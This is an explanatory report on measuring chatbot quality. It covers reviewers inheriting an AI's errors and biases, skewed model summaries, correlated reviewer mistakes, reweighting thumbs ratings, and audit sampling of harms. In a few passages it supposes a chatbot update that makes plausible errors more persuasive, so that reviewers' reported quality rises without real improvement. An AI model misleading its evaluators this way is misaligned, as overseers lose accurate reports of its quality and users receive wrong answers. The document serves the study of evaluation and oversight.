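Vicente and Matute tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. They invented a disease and asked people to diagnose it from images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that samples with more dark cells were positive and those with more light cells were negative, and the other half learned the reverse. Everyone had to pass a practice test first.

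In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 samples. About half saw a label above each sample with a supposed AI's diagnosis. The label was right for 50 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, so the AI's error was systematic. The students who saw the labels could still see the cells and could easily have ignored the labels, but they got an average of 2.2 of those ten samples wrong, compared with 0.7 for the students without the AI.

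The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added 25 samples that everyone classified without help. In the third, 197 people did half of the task with the AI and half alone, in either order. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) later repeated the comparison with a group that never used the AI. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. The 2026 figures for AI users cover only people who weren't warned about AI errors, since the warning reduced the effect.

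| Experiment | While using the AI | Afterwards, without it | People who had not used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 22% | not tested | 7% |
| 2023, second | 35% | 18% | 5–6% |
| 2023, third | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third | 35% | 24% | 4–6% |

In all three experiments that tested people without the AI, those who had used it still made several times as many of these errors as people who hadn't. They were almost perfect on the other samples, so they hadn't just become careless. Many also said they had noticed the AI making mistakes (58% of the AI users in the second 2023 experiment and 81% of participants in the third).

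Practising alone first didn't protect people from the AI's errors. In the third experiment, those who started without the AI got 7% of the misleading samples wrong. Their error rate rose to 37% when the AI began to label the samples, the same as for people who had used it from the start.

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations for the persistent errors. People may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI's labels. As evidence for a learned rule, they point out that the errors barely fell in the third experiment. People also applied the AI's mistake to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the second experiment, former AI users classified 2.9 of five such samples in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 2.2 for the others. But errors on the misleading samples fell by about half in the second experiment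 and by about a third in 2026, so some of them probably depended on seeing the label.

These were artificial tasks. Participants had no earlier knowledge of the disease, and the 2026 version took about 13 minutes, so it can't show how long the habit lasts. But Vicente and Matute cite some evidence from real work, a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively learned the model's criteria.

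A reviewer who learned a wrong rule this way could also misjudge other models. If she has read the same wrong deposit deadline in dozens of confident answers, she may believe it is the law. When a newer model gives the right deadline, she may mark it as a mistake, and the comparison will favour the older model.

### How small biases grow

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) followed a bias from people to an AI and back. Fifty people saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether it looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people said "more sad" 53% of the time.

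The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new groups as sad. When they trained the same kind of network on the true answers, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias, so the bias came from the data.

The bias grew because people's answers were inconsistent as well as slightly biased; only 63% were right. When a network can't predict each answer from the faces, it can still improve its predictions by favouring the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training a network on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". The network called every group "more sad", which is the best strategy for predicting such labels. When the labels were accurate apart from the same small bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

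Finally, 50 new people did the task with the biased network. They judged each group of faces, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the network's answer differed from theirs. More importantly, their first answers changed. Before they used the network, they called 49.9% of groups sad. This rose to an average of 56.3% while they worked with it, and to 61.4% in the last block. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's judgement of the same faces, so they must have learned the bias from earlier cases. Asking reviewers to answer before they see the model's answer would therefore not fully protect them from its bias.

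People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's did not become more biased. When people did see the network's answers, their bias grew less if the researchers presented the network as a person rather than as an AI. People's judgements improved when they worked with an accurate AI.

Developers train models on reviewers' judgements, so a similar loop could form with AI answers. If reviewers often disagree about difficult answers but lean slightly towards confident ones, a model that learns to predict their judgements might favour the confident answer nearly every time. Reviewers would then see confident answers even more often. Glickman and Sharot's experiment makes this loop plausible but doesn't demonstrate it for AI answers, because they studied quick judgements of faces.

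### Summaries and triage

A developer that receives thousands of long complaints may have reviewers read a model's summaries instead of the originals. Errors in those summaries can mislead even a reviewer with sound judgment.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that language models' summaries of product reviews changed the sentiment of the original in 26.5% of cases. To see whether this affected decisions, the researchers chose examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, and had 70 people read either the original reviews or the summaries. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals.

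The university's announcement says customers are "32% more likely" to buy after reading a summary, but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%. The gap also applies only to the extreme examples. Most summaries kept the original sentiment and would presumably have a smaller effect. The models were small or old even when the study came out in 2025, so newer ones may distort less.

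The models also tended to leave out nuances that came late in the text, which could matter a good deal for complaints. A tenant might write three paragraphs about her missing deposit and mention at the end that her landlord had shown her a chatbot's answer. If the summary omits that detail, the reviewer will reasonably file the complaint as a dispute with a landlord. The chatbot's error then goes unrecorded, although the tenant noticed and reported it.

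Models can also select which conversations a person reads. A reviewer who read only the messages GPT-4o-mini picked out of Liu and colleagues' chat logs would have missed most of the feedback, however carefully she read.

Suppose that the developer in the worked example has a model flag suspicious answers for review. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 visible errors, 1,000 of the 10,000 plausible errors and no good answers. The reviewers judge every flagged answer correctly, so they find 10,000 errors. If the developer assumes that all unflagged answers are good, it will estimate quality at 90% instead of 80%. The reviewers will also see only about 100 of the 1,000 answers that harmed somebody, if harmful answers are as likely to be flagged as other plausible errors.

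### When people distrust the model

Reviewers sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject good answers. A lack of knowledge can cause either mistake. One of Beck and colleagues' tables came with a correct suggestion, but recognising this required knowing about two different ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly.

In experiments where people followed an AI's mistakes, they still resisted most of its bad advice. In Vicente and Matute's 2023 experiments, people using the AI still classified more than 60% of the misleading samples correctly. Glickman and Sharot's participants kept their own answer in about two thirds of disagreements with the AI. Reviewers who take on some of the model's errors can therefore bias a score even if most of their judgements are unaffected.

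Beck and colleagues' survey of earlier research suggests when people rely too much on a system and when they distrust it. They tend to rely on it more if it has performed well before and they see its strengths before its weaknesses. They also anchor more on its suggestions when they have little time. After seeing it make mistakes, they become more likely to avoid it, even when it is still more accurate than a person. The difficulty of the task and people's knowledge of AI also matter.

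Beck and colleagues tested for this effect of first impressions in their own experiment by making the first three suggestions all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. This made no clear difference to how the workers judged the next seven. Ten tables may have been too few for trust to build up or break down, or the workers may have judged each table on its own.

Whether the person or the AI knows more also seems to matter. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who know a subject well can tell which advice to reject, while others reject some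 good advice and accept some bad advice.

A reviewer who reads a random selection of a good chatbot's answers will see mostly correct ones, often on subjects she doesn't know well, which makes it easy to trust the chatbot too much. A reviewer who reads only complaints sees one failure after another and may become too suspicious. If a developer used the same staff for both jobs, reading one set of answers could affect how they judged the other.

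### Reviewers in the worked example

Suppose that reviewers read answers drawn at random from all 100,000. They catch every visible error and recognise every good answer, but they mistake half of the plausible errors for good answers. For every 100,000 answers they read, they accept 80,000 good ones and 5,000 plausible errors, so they report that quality is 85% when it is actually 80%.

More generally, let *g* be the share of answers that are good and *p* the share with plausible errors. Let *a* be the share of plausible errors that reviewers accept, and *r* the share of good answers that they wrongly reject. If they catch all the visible errors, then

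reported quality = *g* × (1 − *r*) + *p* × *a*

In the example this is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.85. The number of answers that the reviewers read doesn't appear in the formula. As with thumbs, a larger sample only makes the developer more certain of the wrong figure:

| Answers reviewed | Reported quality | Usual 95% margin of error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85% | ±7 points | 78% to 92% |
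| 1,000 | 85% | ±2.2 points | 82.8% to 87.2% |
| 10,000 | 85% | ±0.7 points | 84.3% to 85.7% |

Only the smallest review has a range that includes the true figure. The developer chose the answers at random, so the reviews, unlike thumbs ratings, have no selection bias to correct. The remaining error comes entirely from the reviewers' judgement.

If reviewers also reject one good answer in 16, they reject 5,000 good answers and accept 5,000 plausible errors. The two kinds of mistake cancel out, so the 80% they report is correct by luck. But a quarter of the 20,000 answers they reject are good. If the developer trains a model on these judgements, the model will learn to avoid some right answers and repeat some wrong ones.

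A change in the reported figure can also mislead. Suppose an update makes the chatbot more persuasive but no more accurate, so that reviewers accept 80% of plausible errors instead of 50%. The developer would see reported quality rise from 85% to 88%, although the chatbot makes as many mistakes as before.

### Agreement between reviewers

Developers can check their reviewers' work by having two people judge the same answers and measuring how often they agree. Agreement makes a conclusion more likely to be right if the reviewers reached it independently. But two reviewers who have read the same persuasive answer aren't independent, and they may agree because it misled them both.

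Suppose that each of two reviewers accepts half of the plausible errors in the example and judges everything else correctly. Each is therefore right about 95% of all answers. How often they agree depends on whether the same errors fool them:

| Which plausible errors each reviewer accepts | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Accuracy of each reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, independently of the other reviewer | 95% | 0.80 | 95% |
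| The same half | 100% | 1.00 | 95% |
| All of them | 100% | 1.00 | 90% |

Comparing two reviewers' judgments is most useful when their mistakes are independent, which is also when they agree least. They disagree on 5,000 answers, all of them plausible errors, and the developer can send these to someone else. When the same errors fool both reviewers, there are no disagreements to look into. In the last row, the reviewers agree perfectly but are less accurate than before.

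There is evidence that reviewers who start from a machine's suggestions make similar mistakes. Beck and colleagues cite Fort and Sagot (2010), who found that people's errors were more systematic when they corrected a machine's labels than when they labelled text from scratch. Beck and colleagues also warn that some studies reporting high-quality labels from machine suggestions may have overestimated quality, because they measured it by how often people agreed, and everyone saw the same suggestions.

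Adding more reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 30% of plausible errors, and the developer goes by the majority. If they miss errors independently, the majority misses about 22%. If they all miss the same ones, the majority still misses 30%, no better than a single reviewer.

Reviewers can also seem to confirm what users think, because plausible errors that please users also persuade some reviewers. In the example, true quality is 80%, but reviewers put it at 85%, and thumbs ratings give an estimate of 90% even after a perfect correction for who clicks. A developer who has only the two estimates might wrongly conclude that the true figure lies between them.

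## Reweighting the ratings already collected

The correction for who clicks was perfect in the worked example because it used the exact response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Real developers don't know those rates, so they usually reweight the ratings by something they can see, such as the topic of the question. Pollsters similarly give each pensioner less weight when a sample has too many of them.

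### Weighting by response rate and by group size

Inverse-probability weighting counts each rating in inverse proportion to the chance of receiving it. If users rate one in 25 answers of some kind, each of those ratings stands for 25 answers. Let *N* be the number of answers, *Fᵢ* the rating of answer *i* (1 for thumbs-up, 0 for thumbs-down) and *sᵢ* the chance that answer *i* gets a rating. Then, summing over the rated answers,

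estimated satisfaction = (1 / *N*) × sum of (*Fᵢ* / *sᵢ*)

Post-stratification sorts the answers into groups, finds the share of positive ratings in each, and averages those shares by the groups' true sizes. If group *c* has *n* answers, *m* ratings and *y* positive ratings, then, summing over the groups,

estimated satisfaction = sum of (*n* / *N*) × (*y* / *m*)

The developer has all the conversations, so it knows *n* even for groups that few people rate. If it uses *m* / *n* as the chance of a rating in each group, the two formulas give the same result, because dividing *y* by *m* / *n* is the same as multiplying *y* / *m* by *n*.

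Suppose that 20,000 of the 100,000 answers in the worked example are about code and 80,000 give everyday advice. Users are satisfied with 70% of the code answers and 95% of the advice, so overall satisfaction is still 90%. Suppose also, for now, that users rate 4% of the code answers and 1% of the advice, whether or not they are satisfied.

| Topic | Answers | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Positive share |
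|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 20,000 | 560 | 240 | 70% |
| Advice | 80,000 | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Both | 100,000 | 1,320 | 280 | 82.5% |

The raw score is too low because half of the ratings are for code, but only a fifth of the answers are. Post-stratification weights the approval rates for code (70%) and advice (95%) by their shares of the answers, which gives 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 95% = 90%. Inverse-probability weighting gives the same result. Each code rating counts for 25 answers and each advice rating for 100, so the thumbs-up represent 560 × 25 + 760 × 100 = 90,000 of the 100,000 answers.

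Such estimates are unstable when response rates are very low. In a topic where users rate one answer in 2,000, a single misclick counts as 2,000 wrong ratings. *On the Opportunity of Causal Learning in Recommendation Systems* (2022) describes a remedy by Schnabel and colleagues, who divide the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of answers. This makes the estimate more stable but adds no information about the topic.

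### When dissatisfied users click more often

Both methods assume that, within a group, whether a user responds is unrelated to the quality of the answer:

P(*R* = 1 | *Y*, *c*) = P(*R* = 1 | *c*)

As before, *R* is 1 if the user rated the answer, *Y* is 1 if the answer was good, and *c* is the group. People may rate code answers more often than advice, but reweighting requires that satisfied and dissatisfied people who asked about code be equally likely to rate the answer.

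*A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) notes that ratings easily violate this kind of assumption, for example because people on film websites are more likely to rate films they like. Chatbot users are probably more likely to rate answers they dislike. Product reviews over-represent both very positive and very negative opinions, according to research cited by Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*. A developer therefore can't safely reuse a correction designed for another kind of service.

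If satisfied users rate 1% of answers and dissatisfied users 4% in both topics, as in the original worked example, the ratings look like this:

| Topic | Satisfied users | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 70% | 140 | 240 | 37% |
| Advice | 95% | 760 | 160 | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 900 | 400 | 69% |

Post-stratification now gives 0.2 × 37% + 0.8 × 83%, or about 73%. It removes only four of the 21 points of error, because the positive share is too low within each topic as well as overall. Narrower topics would not necessarily help. Morandi and Viswanathan note that even among users asking how to reset a password, frustrated users might give feedback more readily than satisfied ones.

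### Two counts and three unknowns

The ratings in a single topic can't reveal how large the imbalance is. Let *q* be the share of answers that satisfied the user, and let *r₊* and *r₋* be the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. On average,

thumbs-up = *n* × *q* × *r₊*

thumbs-down = *n* × (1 − *q*) × *r₋*

The developer knows *n* and both counts, but it has two equations and three unknowns. Very different values fit the 80,000 advice answers equally well:

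| Share satisfied | Response rate if satisfied | Response rate if dissatisfied | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 4% | 760 | 160 |
| 50% | 1.9% | 0.4% | 760 | 160 |
| 83% | 1.15% | 1.15% | 760 | 160 |

Even unlimited data of this kind would not determine *q*, so statisticians say that it is not identified. Post-stratification gives the last row because it assumes that the two response rates are equal.

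Adding topics doesn't help if each has its own response rates, since every topic brings two more counts and three more unknowns. But *A Semi-Synthetic Dataset Generation Framework for Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2022) mentions that there are special cases in which data missing not at random still determine the answer. One arises when satisfied users click equally often in every topic, and so do dissatisfied users. If each thumbs-up stands for *u* answers and each thumbs-down for *v*, the two topics give

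140*u* + 240*v* = 20,000

760*u* + 160*v* = 80,000

The only solution is *u* = 100 and *v* = 25, which gives the correct figure of 90%. However, the result is sensitive to the assumption. If users satisfied with the code answers click only 0.5% of the time, they give 70 thumbs-up instead of 140. The same method gives *u* ≈ 93 and *v* ≈ 56, and an estimate of 78%. This estimate is 12 points too low, but the developer would have no way to notice because both values look reasonable.

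### A test on simulated feedback

Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco tested several corrections on 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers by language models. GPT-4 had scored each answer from 1 to 10, and they used these scores to measure quality, counting an answer as good if it scored at least 7. Their sample contained 20,000 answers.

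They first sorted the prompts into topics automatically. A text encoder turned each prompt into 768 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings got similar numbers. An algorithm called UMAP reduced these to five, and another, HDBSCAN, found 18 clusters where many prompts lay close together, on subjects from debugging to creative writing. All four answers to a prompt went into the same cluster, so the clusters reflected what people asked and not how the models answered.

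Morandi and Viswanathan then hid the scores and simulated the clicks. For each cluster, they drew a response rate between 2% and 12% for good answers and set the rate for bad answers at one to ten times that. Every simulated click was correct, with a thumbs-up for a good answer and a thumbs-down for a bad one. Overall, 16.7% of answers got a rating.

Their corrections use a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the quality of all the clusters together. It treats each cluster's quality as a draw from a common distribution, whose shape it learns from the data:

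*q* for each cluster ~ Beta(α, β)

This pulls the estimate for a cluster with five ratings strongly towards the overall average, while one with 500 ratings hardly moves. It reduces noise in small clusters but doesn't address who clicks. For that, the versions of the model make different assumptions about response rates:

| Method | Assumption about response rates | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
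| Raw share of thumbs-up | Same for everyone | 26% | not given |
| Inverse-probability weighting | Same for good and bad answers within a cluster | 38% | not given |
| Basic hierarchical model | Same for good and bad answers within a cluster | 36% | 33% to 40% |
| Shared rates | Differ for good and bad answers, same in every cluster | 85% | 83% to 86% |
| Single global model | Differ for good and bad answers, no clusters | 37% | 19% to 59% |
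| Separate rates, vague priors | Differ by quality and cluster | 30% | 14% to 53% |
| Separate rates, informed priors | Differ by quality and cluster, within a likely range | 55% | 38% to 72% |

True quality was 62.5%. Inverse-probability weighting and the basic model underestimated it because bad answers attracted more clicks than good ones within clusters. The model with shared rates overestimated it, with too little uncertainty, because the rates differed between clusters.

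The most successful model used informed priors. A prior is a starting belief, expressed as a probability distribution, that is updated with the data. Morandi and Viswanathan centred one prior on a response rate of 7% for good answers, and another on a rate 2.5 times as high for bad ones. Both priors allowed for a wide range of other values. They put no comparable prior on quality itself, because that would have assumed the result in advance.

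They repeated the test with different limits on how much more often bad answers could get a rating. The table shows how far each estimate was from the truth, in percentage points.

| Highest ratio of response rates | Raw score | Inverse-probability weighting | Informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 to 1 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 to 1 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 to 1 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

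When good and bad answers were equally likely to get a rating, inverse-probability weighting was almost exactly right. The informed model did much worse than the raw score, because its prior was based on an imbalance that didn't exist. The informed priors helped only when they were roughly accurate.

### Why a good fit doesn't settle the matter

Developers often choose between statistical models by checking which predicts the data better. Morandi and Viswanathan ran this check by leaving out each cluster in turn and scoring how well the models predicted its counts. The informed model scored −133.6 and the basic one −134.7, a difference within the margin of error. Yet the basic model's estimate of quality was 26 points from the truth, and the informed model's was 8.

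The test can't separate the two because it scores predictions of ratings, and different combinations of quality and response rates predict the same ratings. In the advice table above, for example, all three rows fit the 920 ratings perfectly but imply different things about the 79,080 unrated answers.

The problem is general. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove that for any model in which missingness depends on the missing values, another model without that dependence fits the observed data equally well. They split the fitted model into a part that describes the observed data and a part that predicts the missing values. They keep the first part, which is the only one that can be tested against the data, and replace the second with the predictions that would follow if the data were missing at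 random. The fit stays the same, but the predictions generally change.

They illustrate this with a survey from late 1990 about Slovenian independence, in which some people answered "don't know". Estimates that treated these answers as missing at random came close to the result of the later plebiscite, and did better than a model that let non-response depend on how people meant to vote. A more elaborate model isn't necessarily safer, and in this case only the vote itself showed which assumption was better.

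### How far to trust the 55%

Morandi and Viswanathan say they calibrated the prior for good answers on the simulator, which gave it an advantage no real developer would have. They drew the simulated response rates evenly between 2% and 12% and centred the prior on the average, 7%.

In practice, they suggest setting the priors from the dashboard by assuming that quality (*q*) is about 50%. The response rate for good answers (*r₊*) is then twice the number of thumbs-up per answer, and the ratio of the two response rates is the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up. They argue that this isn't circular, because it needs no labelled answers and the priors are wide. But thumbs-up per answer equals *q* × *r₊*, so setting *r₊* to twice that number makes *q* one half, whatever the ratings are.

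This does little harm in their simulation, where true quality was not far from 50%. In the worked example, 90% of users are satisfied, and users give 0.9 thumbs-up and 0.4 thumbs-down per 100 answers. The shortcut would centre the priors on a response rate of 1.8% for satisfied users, with dissatisfied users clicking 0.44 times as often. The correct values are 1% and four times as often. Under the prior on the ratio, values up to about 1.8 times its centre are quite likely, but the correct ratio is about nine times its centre. The prior would therefore pull the estimate away from 90% and towards 50%.

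Morandi and Viswanathan say the priors can absorb the error as long as true quality is between 30% and 70%, a range they call wider than is reasonable for any commercial product. Yet they also cite a deployment whose quality they put at 83%. As further support, they cite unnamed industry surveys as finding 1.5 to 6 times as much negative feedback as positive. Such a ratio would depend on how many answers were bad as well as how readily people complain about them.

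The paper's strongest evidence is a test with 50 sets of simulated ratings, in which the informed model's 95% interval always contained the true quality and the basic model's never did. However, the informed model's intervals were typically 40 points wide, and the true quality was 62.5% in all 50 runs. A method that ignored the ratings and always reported "38% to 72%" would also have been right every time. A more demanding test would vary the true quality and check whether the estimates changed with it.

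The simulation also makes the problem easier than it is in practice:

- Every click reports quality correctly, so there are no plausible errors.
- GPT-4's scores stand in for the truth. Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge that language models used as judges have known biases, such as those related to an answer's length, and that they tested only whether the corrections recover quality as GPT-4 scored it.
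- Users rated 16.7% of the answers, compared with the 0.5% to 5% that Morandi and Viswanathan give for real deployments. With fewer ratings, the estimate would lean more heavily on the priors.
- HDBSCAN left 9,768 of the 20,000 answers outside any cluster, and Morandi and Viswanathan discarded them. They reasoned that such scattered prompts can't support a reliable estimate, and found that the methods kept the same order of accuracy when they changed the minimum cluster size. But a developer wants to know about unusual questions too, and a chatbot may well do worse on them.

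The claim that a real system went from 34% to 83% after correction is no better supported. The earlier filing behind it, Gupta and Morandi's *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (2025), is a defensive publication, a disclosure meant to stop others from patenting an idea. According to the 2026 paper, the filing's core method is the basic model, which missed by 26 points in the simulation.

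### What outside information can add

Reweighting can work if the developer learns the response rates from a source other than the ratings. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) points out that the weighting method of Schnabel and colleagues relied on ratings from a randomised trial or on separate information about users and items. A chatbot developer could estimate response rates from a random audit that also measures satisfaction among users who left no rating.

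In the worked example, the developer needs to know only the ratio of the two response rates:

| How readily dissatisfied users click, compared with satisfied ones | Estimated satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Equally | 69% |
| Twice as readily | 82% |
| Four times as readily | 90% |
| Ten times as readily | 96% |

Even with the correct ratio, reweighting recovers only users' satisfaction and still counts plausible errors as good answers.

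### Bounds when there is no outside information

A developer that doesn't know the response rates can report the range of satisfaction rates consistent with the ratings. Chen and colleagues set out the widest such range, following earlier work by the economist Charles Manski. The lower end is the rate if every user who gave no rating was dissatisfied, and the upper end is the rate if they were all satisfied. For thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, the width of the range equals the share of answers without a rating. In the worked example, the range is 0.9% to 99.6%, which is valid but too wide to be useful.

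Modest assumptions narrow the range considerably. If the developer assumes that, within each topic, dissatisfied users are one to ten times as likely to click as satisfied users, satisfaction must be between 73% and 95%. The lower end is the post-stratified estimate, which was too low but is a valid minimum under this assumption.

Collecting more ratings at the same response rates wouldn't narrow this range. Molenberghs, Kenward and Goetghebeur (2001) distinguish imprecision, which comes from a limited sample, from ignorance, which comes from missing data, and more ratings would reduce only the imprecision.

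Chen and colleagues narrow the range by using a language model to assess every conversation, whether or not the user rated it. Suppose the model labels the problem as resolved in 80% of the conversations that users rated as satisfactory and 30% of those they rated as unsatisfactory. If it labels the problem as resolved in 75% of the unrated conversations, then users were satisfied with 90% of them, because 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%. The reasoning is the same as in the two-topic equations, with the model's label in place of the topic. The labels can be biased or often wrong, as long as they relate to satisfaction in the same way in rated and unrated conversations. With a five-point rating scale, a yes-or-no label is usually consistent with several mixtures of ratings, so the result is a range.

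The method assumes that, among equally satisfied users with similar known characteristics, the model's verdict is unrelated to whether they leave a rating. The developer can't test this on its own data. The assumption would fail if, for example, users who typed angry messages got lower verdicts from the model and were also more likely to leave a rating than equally dissatisfied users who didn't. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend asking the model factual questions, such as whether the problem was resolved, rather than asking it to imitate the customer. They also show how to widen the range to allow for a given violation of the assumption.

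They tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which independent annotators had rated from 1 to 5. Language models playing invented customers were used to select which ratings to hide. The range for the average rating was 2.05 points wide without the verdicts and 0.23 points wide with them. The midpoint of the narrower range was typically within 0.06 points of the true average.

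These results are encouraging, but a width of 2.05 on a scale that spans four points means that about half of the simulated customers left a rating, whereas only a few percent of chatbot users do. Real customers may also decide whether to click for reasons that the simulated ones didn't have. The annotators judged satisfaction from the text of the conversation, so they could have counted a plausible error as a success even if the range around their average is narrow.

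## Drawing a planned sample of answers and people

A developer that reweights its ratings still has to guess the satisfaction of users who never clicked. In a planned sample, the developer chooses which answers to review or people to ask, so it knows each one's chance of selection. It can then estimate results for all answers or users without guessing who would have volunteered.

### Random audits

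In a random audit, the developer lists every answer the chatbot gave, has a computer pick some at random, and has reviewers judge all of those, whether or not users rated them. In the worked example, the computer might pick 400 of the 100,000 answers, so that each stands for 250. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they should find about 320 good answers, 40 visible errors and 40 plausible errors.

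For a share *p* and a sample of *n* answers, the standard error, or typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error here is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points. About 95% of such samples give a figure within two standard errors, or 4 points, of the true 80%. The 1,300 clicks gave 69%, and a perfect correction for who clicked gave 90%. The audit is more accurate with less than a third as many judgements, provided the reviewers are good. Reviewers who accept half of the plausible errors would still report 85%. The total number of answers doesn't appear in the formula, so an audit of 400 would be about as accurate for a chatbot that gave 10 million answers.

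An audit's estimate doesn't apply to answers missing from the list it samples, such as those in conversations that users deleted or from workplaces whose contracts forbid review. Reviewers also have to judge every answer in the sample. If 320 of 400 sampled answers are good, the estimate should be 80%. But if reviewers set aside 40 answers as too difficult, and half of those are good, 300 of the remaining 360 are good and the estimate rises to 83%.

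The developer must also decide whether to give equal weight to each answer or to each user. An audit that samples answers directly gives heavy users more influence, because they receive more answers. To measure the average user's experience, the developer could pick users first and then one answer from each.

Four hundred answers are too few to track modest changes. The standard error of the difference between two audits of this size is about 2.8 percentage points, so if quality fell from 80% to 76%, the developer couldn't tell the drop from chance variation. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many answers.

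If the developer divides the sample among its reviewers at random, it can also compare the reviewers' judgments. *Sample survey theory and methods* credits Mahalanobis (1946) with this technique, which he used to measure survey interviewers' errors. If one reviewer accepts 90 of her 100 answers and another accepts 70 of his 100, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison can't reveal a mistake that all the reviewers make.

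### Sampling rare harms

In the worked example, the 1,000 harms to outsiders are 1% of answers, so a simple random sample of 400 would contain four on average. It could easily contain as few as one or as many as eight, giving estimates from 0.25% to 2%. The standard error is 0.50 percentage points, half the rate being estimated.

Stratified sampling makes better use of the same 400 reviews. The developer sorts all the answers into groups, or strata, and samples each group separately. Suppose a risk classifier, a model that scores answers for possible harm, puts 10,000 answers in a high-risk group that includes 800 of the 1,000 harms. If the developer samples 200 answers from this group and 200 from the other 90,000, it should find about 16 harms in the first sample and usually none or one in the second.

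Those 16 harms are 4% of the 400 answers, four times the true rate, because the developer deliberately looked where harm was likely. To get back to the whole, it weights each group by its size, as in post-stratification:

estimated harm rate = (10,000 / 100,000) × *p₁* + (90,000 / 100,000) × *p₂*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of harmful answers in the high-risk sample and the other sample. Each harmful answer found in the high-risk sample stands for 50, and each one found in the other sample stands for 450. If reviewers find 16 in the high-risk sample and none in the other, the estimate is 0.8%. If they find 16 and one, it is 1.25%. Over many audits, the estimates would average 1%.

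| How the developer picks 400 answers | Harms it should find | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all answers | 4 | 0.50 points |
| 200 from each group, with a useful classifier | 16 | 0.36 points |
| 200 from each group, with a classifier no better than chance | 4 | 0.64 points |
| All 400 from the high-risk group | 32 | Unknown for the whole |

The last option finds the most harms, which may help a developer that wants examples to study, but it gives no information about the other 90,000 answers. If the classifier misses bad advice about deposits, and all 200 harms outside the high-risk group are of that kind, the developer will never find one, however many flagged answers it reads. If it reads 200 answers from outside the group, it has a 36% chance of finding at least one in a single audit. If it repeats the audit monthly on new answers, it is almost certain to find one within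 a year.

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has used a more flexible version daily for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. The system gives every item its own chance of selection, in proportion to

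number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

It later corrects for this with inverse-probability weighting. The small constant gives every item a chance of being drawn, even one with a risk score close to zero. New items with no score yet get a typical one.

Using risk scores to choose the sample raised the share of violations in it by a factor of 6 to 11 for three kinds of violation. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores much less accurate in a simulation, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the margin of error grew by 63%. Relying too heavily on the scores also caused problems, because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights.

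Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't check them. But Dobi and colleagues report that the rates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, as one would expect if many people who see harmful content don't report it.

A sample of chatbot conversations could also be stratified by topic. *Who's in Charge?* found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, but the rate there was below 1%. Reviewers working from a simple random sample would therefore spend much of their time on conversations about code.

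All these calculations assume that reviewers can recognise a harm. A reviewer can see from the text that the advice about a deposit is wrong, but usually can't tell whether the landlord followed it.

### Asking people who gave no rating

In 1946, Hansen and Hurwitz proposed a two-stage method for dealing with people who don't reply to surveys. As *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* explains, researchers first mail everyone an inexpensive questionnaire, then conduct more expensive interviews with a random subsample of those who didn't reply.

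The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, used this design in 2004. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) illustrates it with an example of 5,000 households, where 2,500 give an interview in the first stage. The researchers then concentrate on a random half of the other 2,500. If 500 of those 1,250 households agree to an interview, each counts twice, because it also represents a household that the researchers dropped. The weighted response rate is (2,500 + 2 × 500) / 5,000, or 70%.

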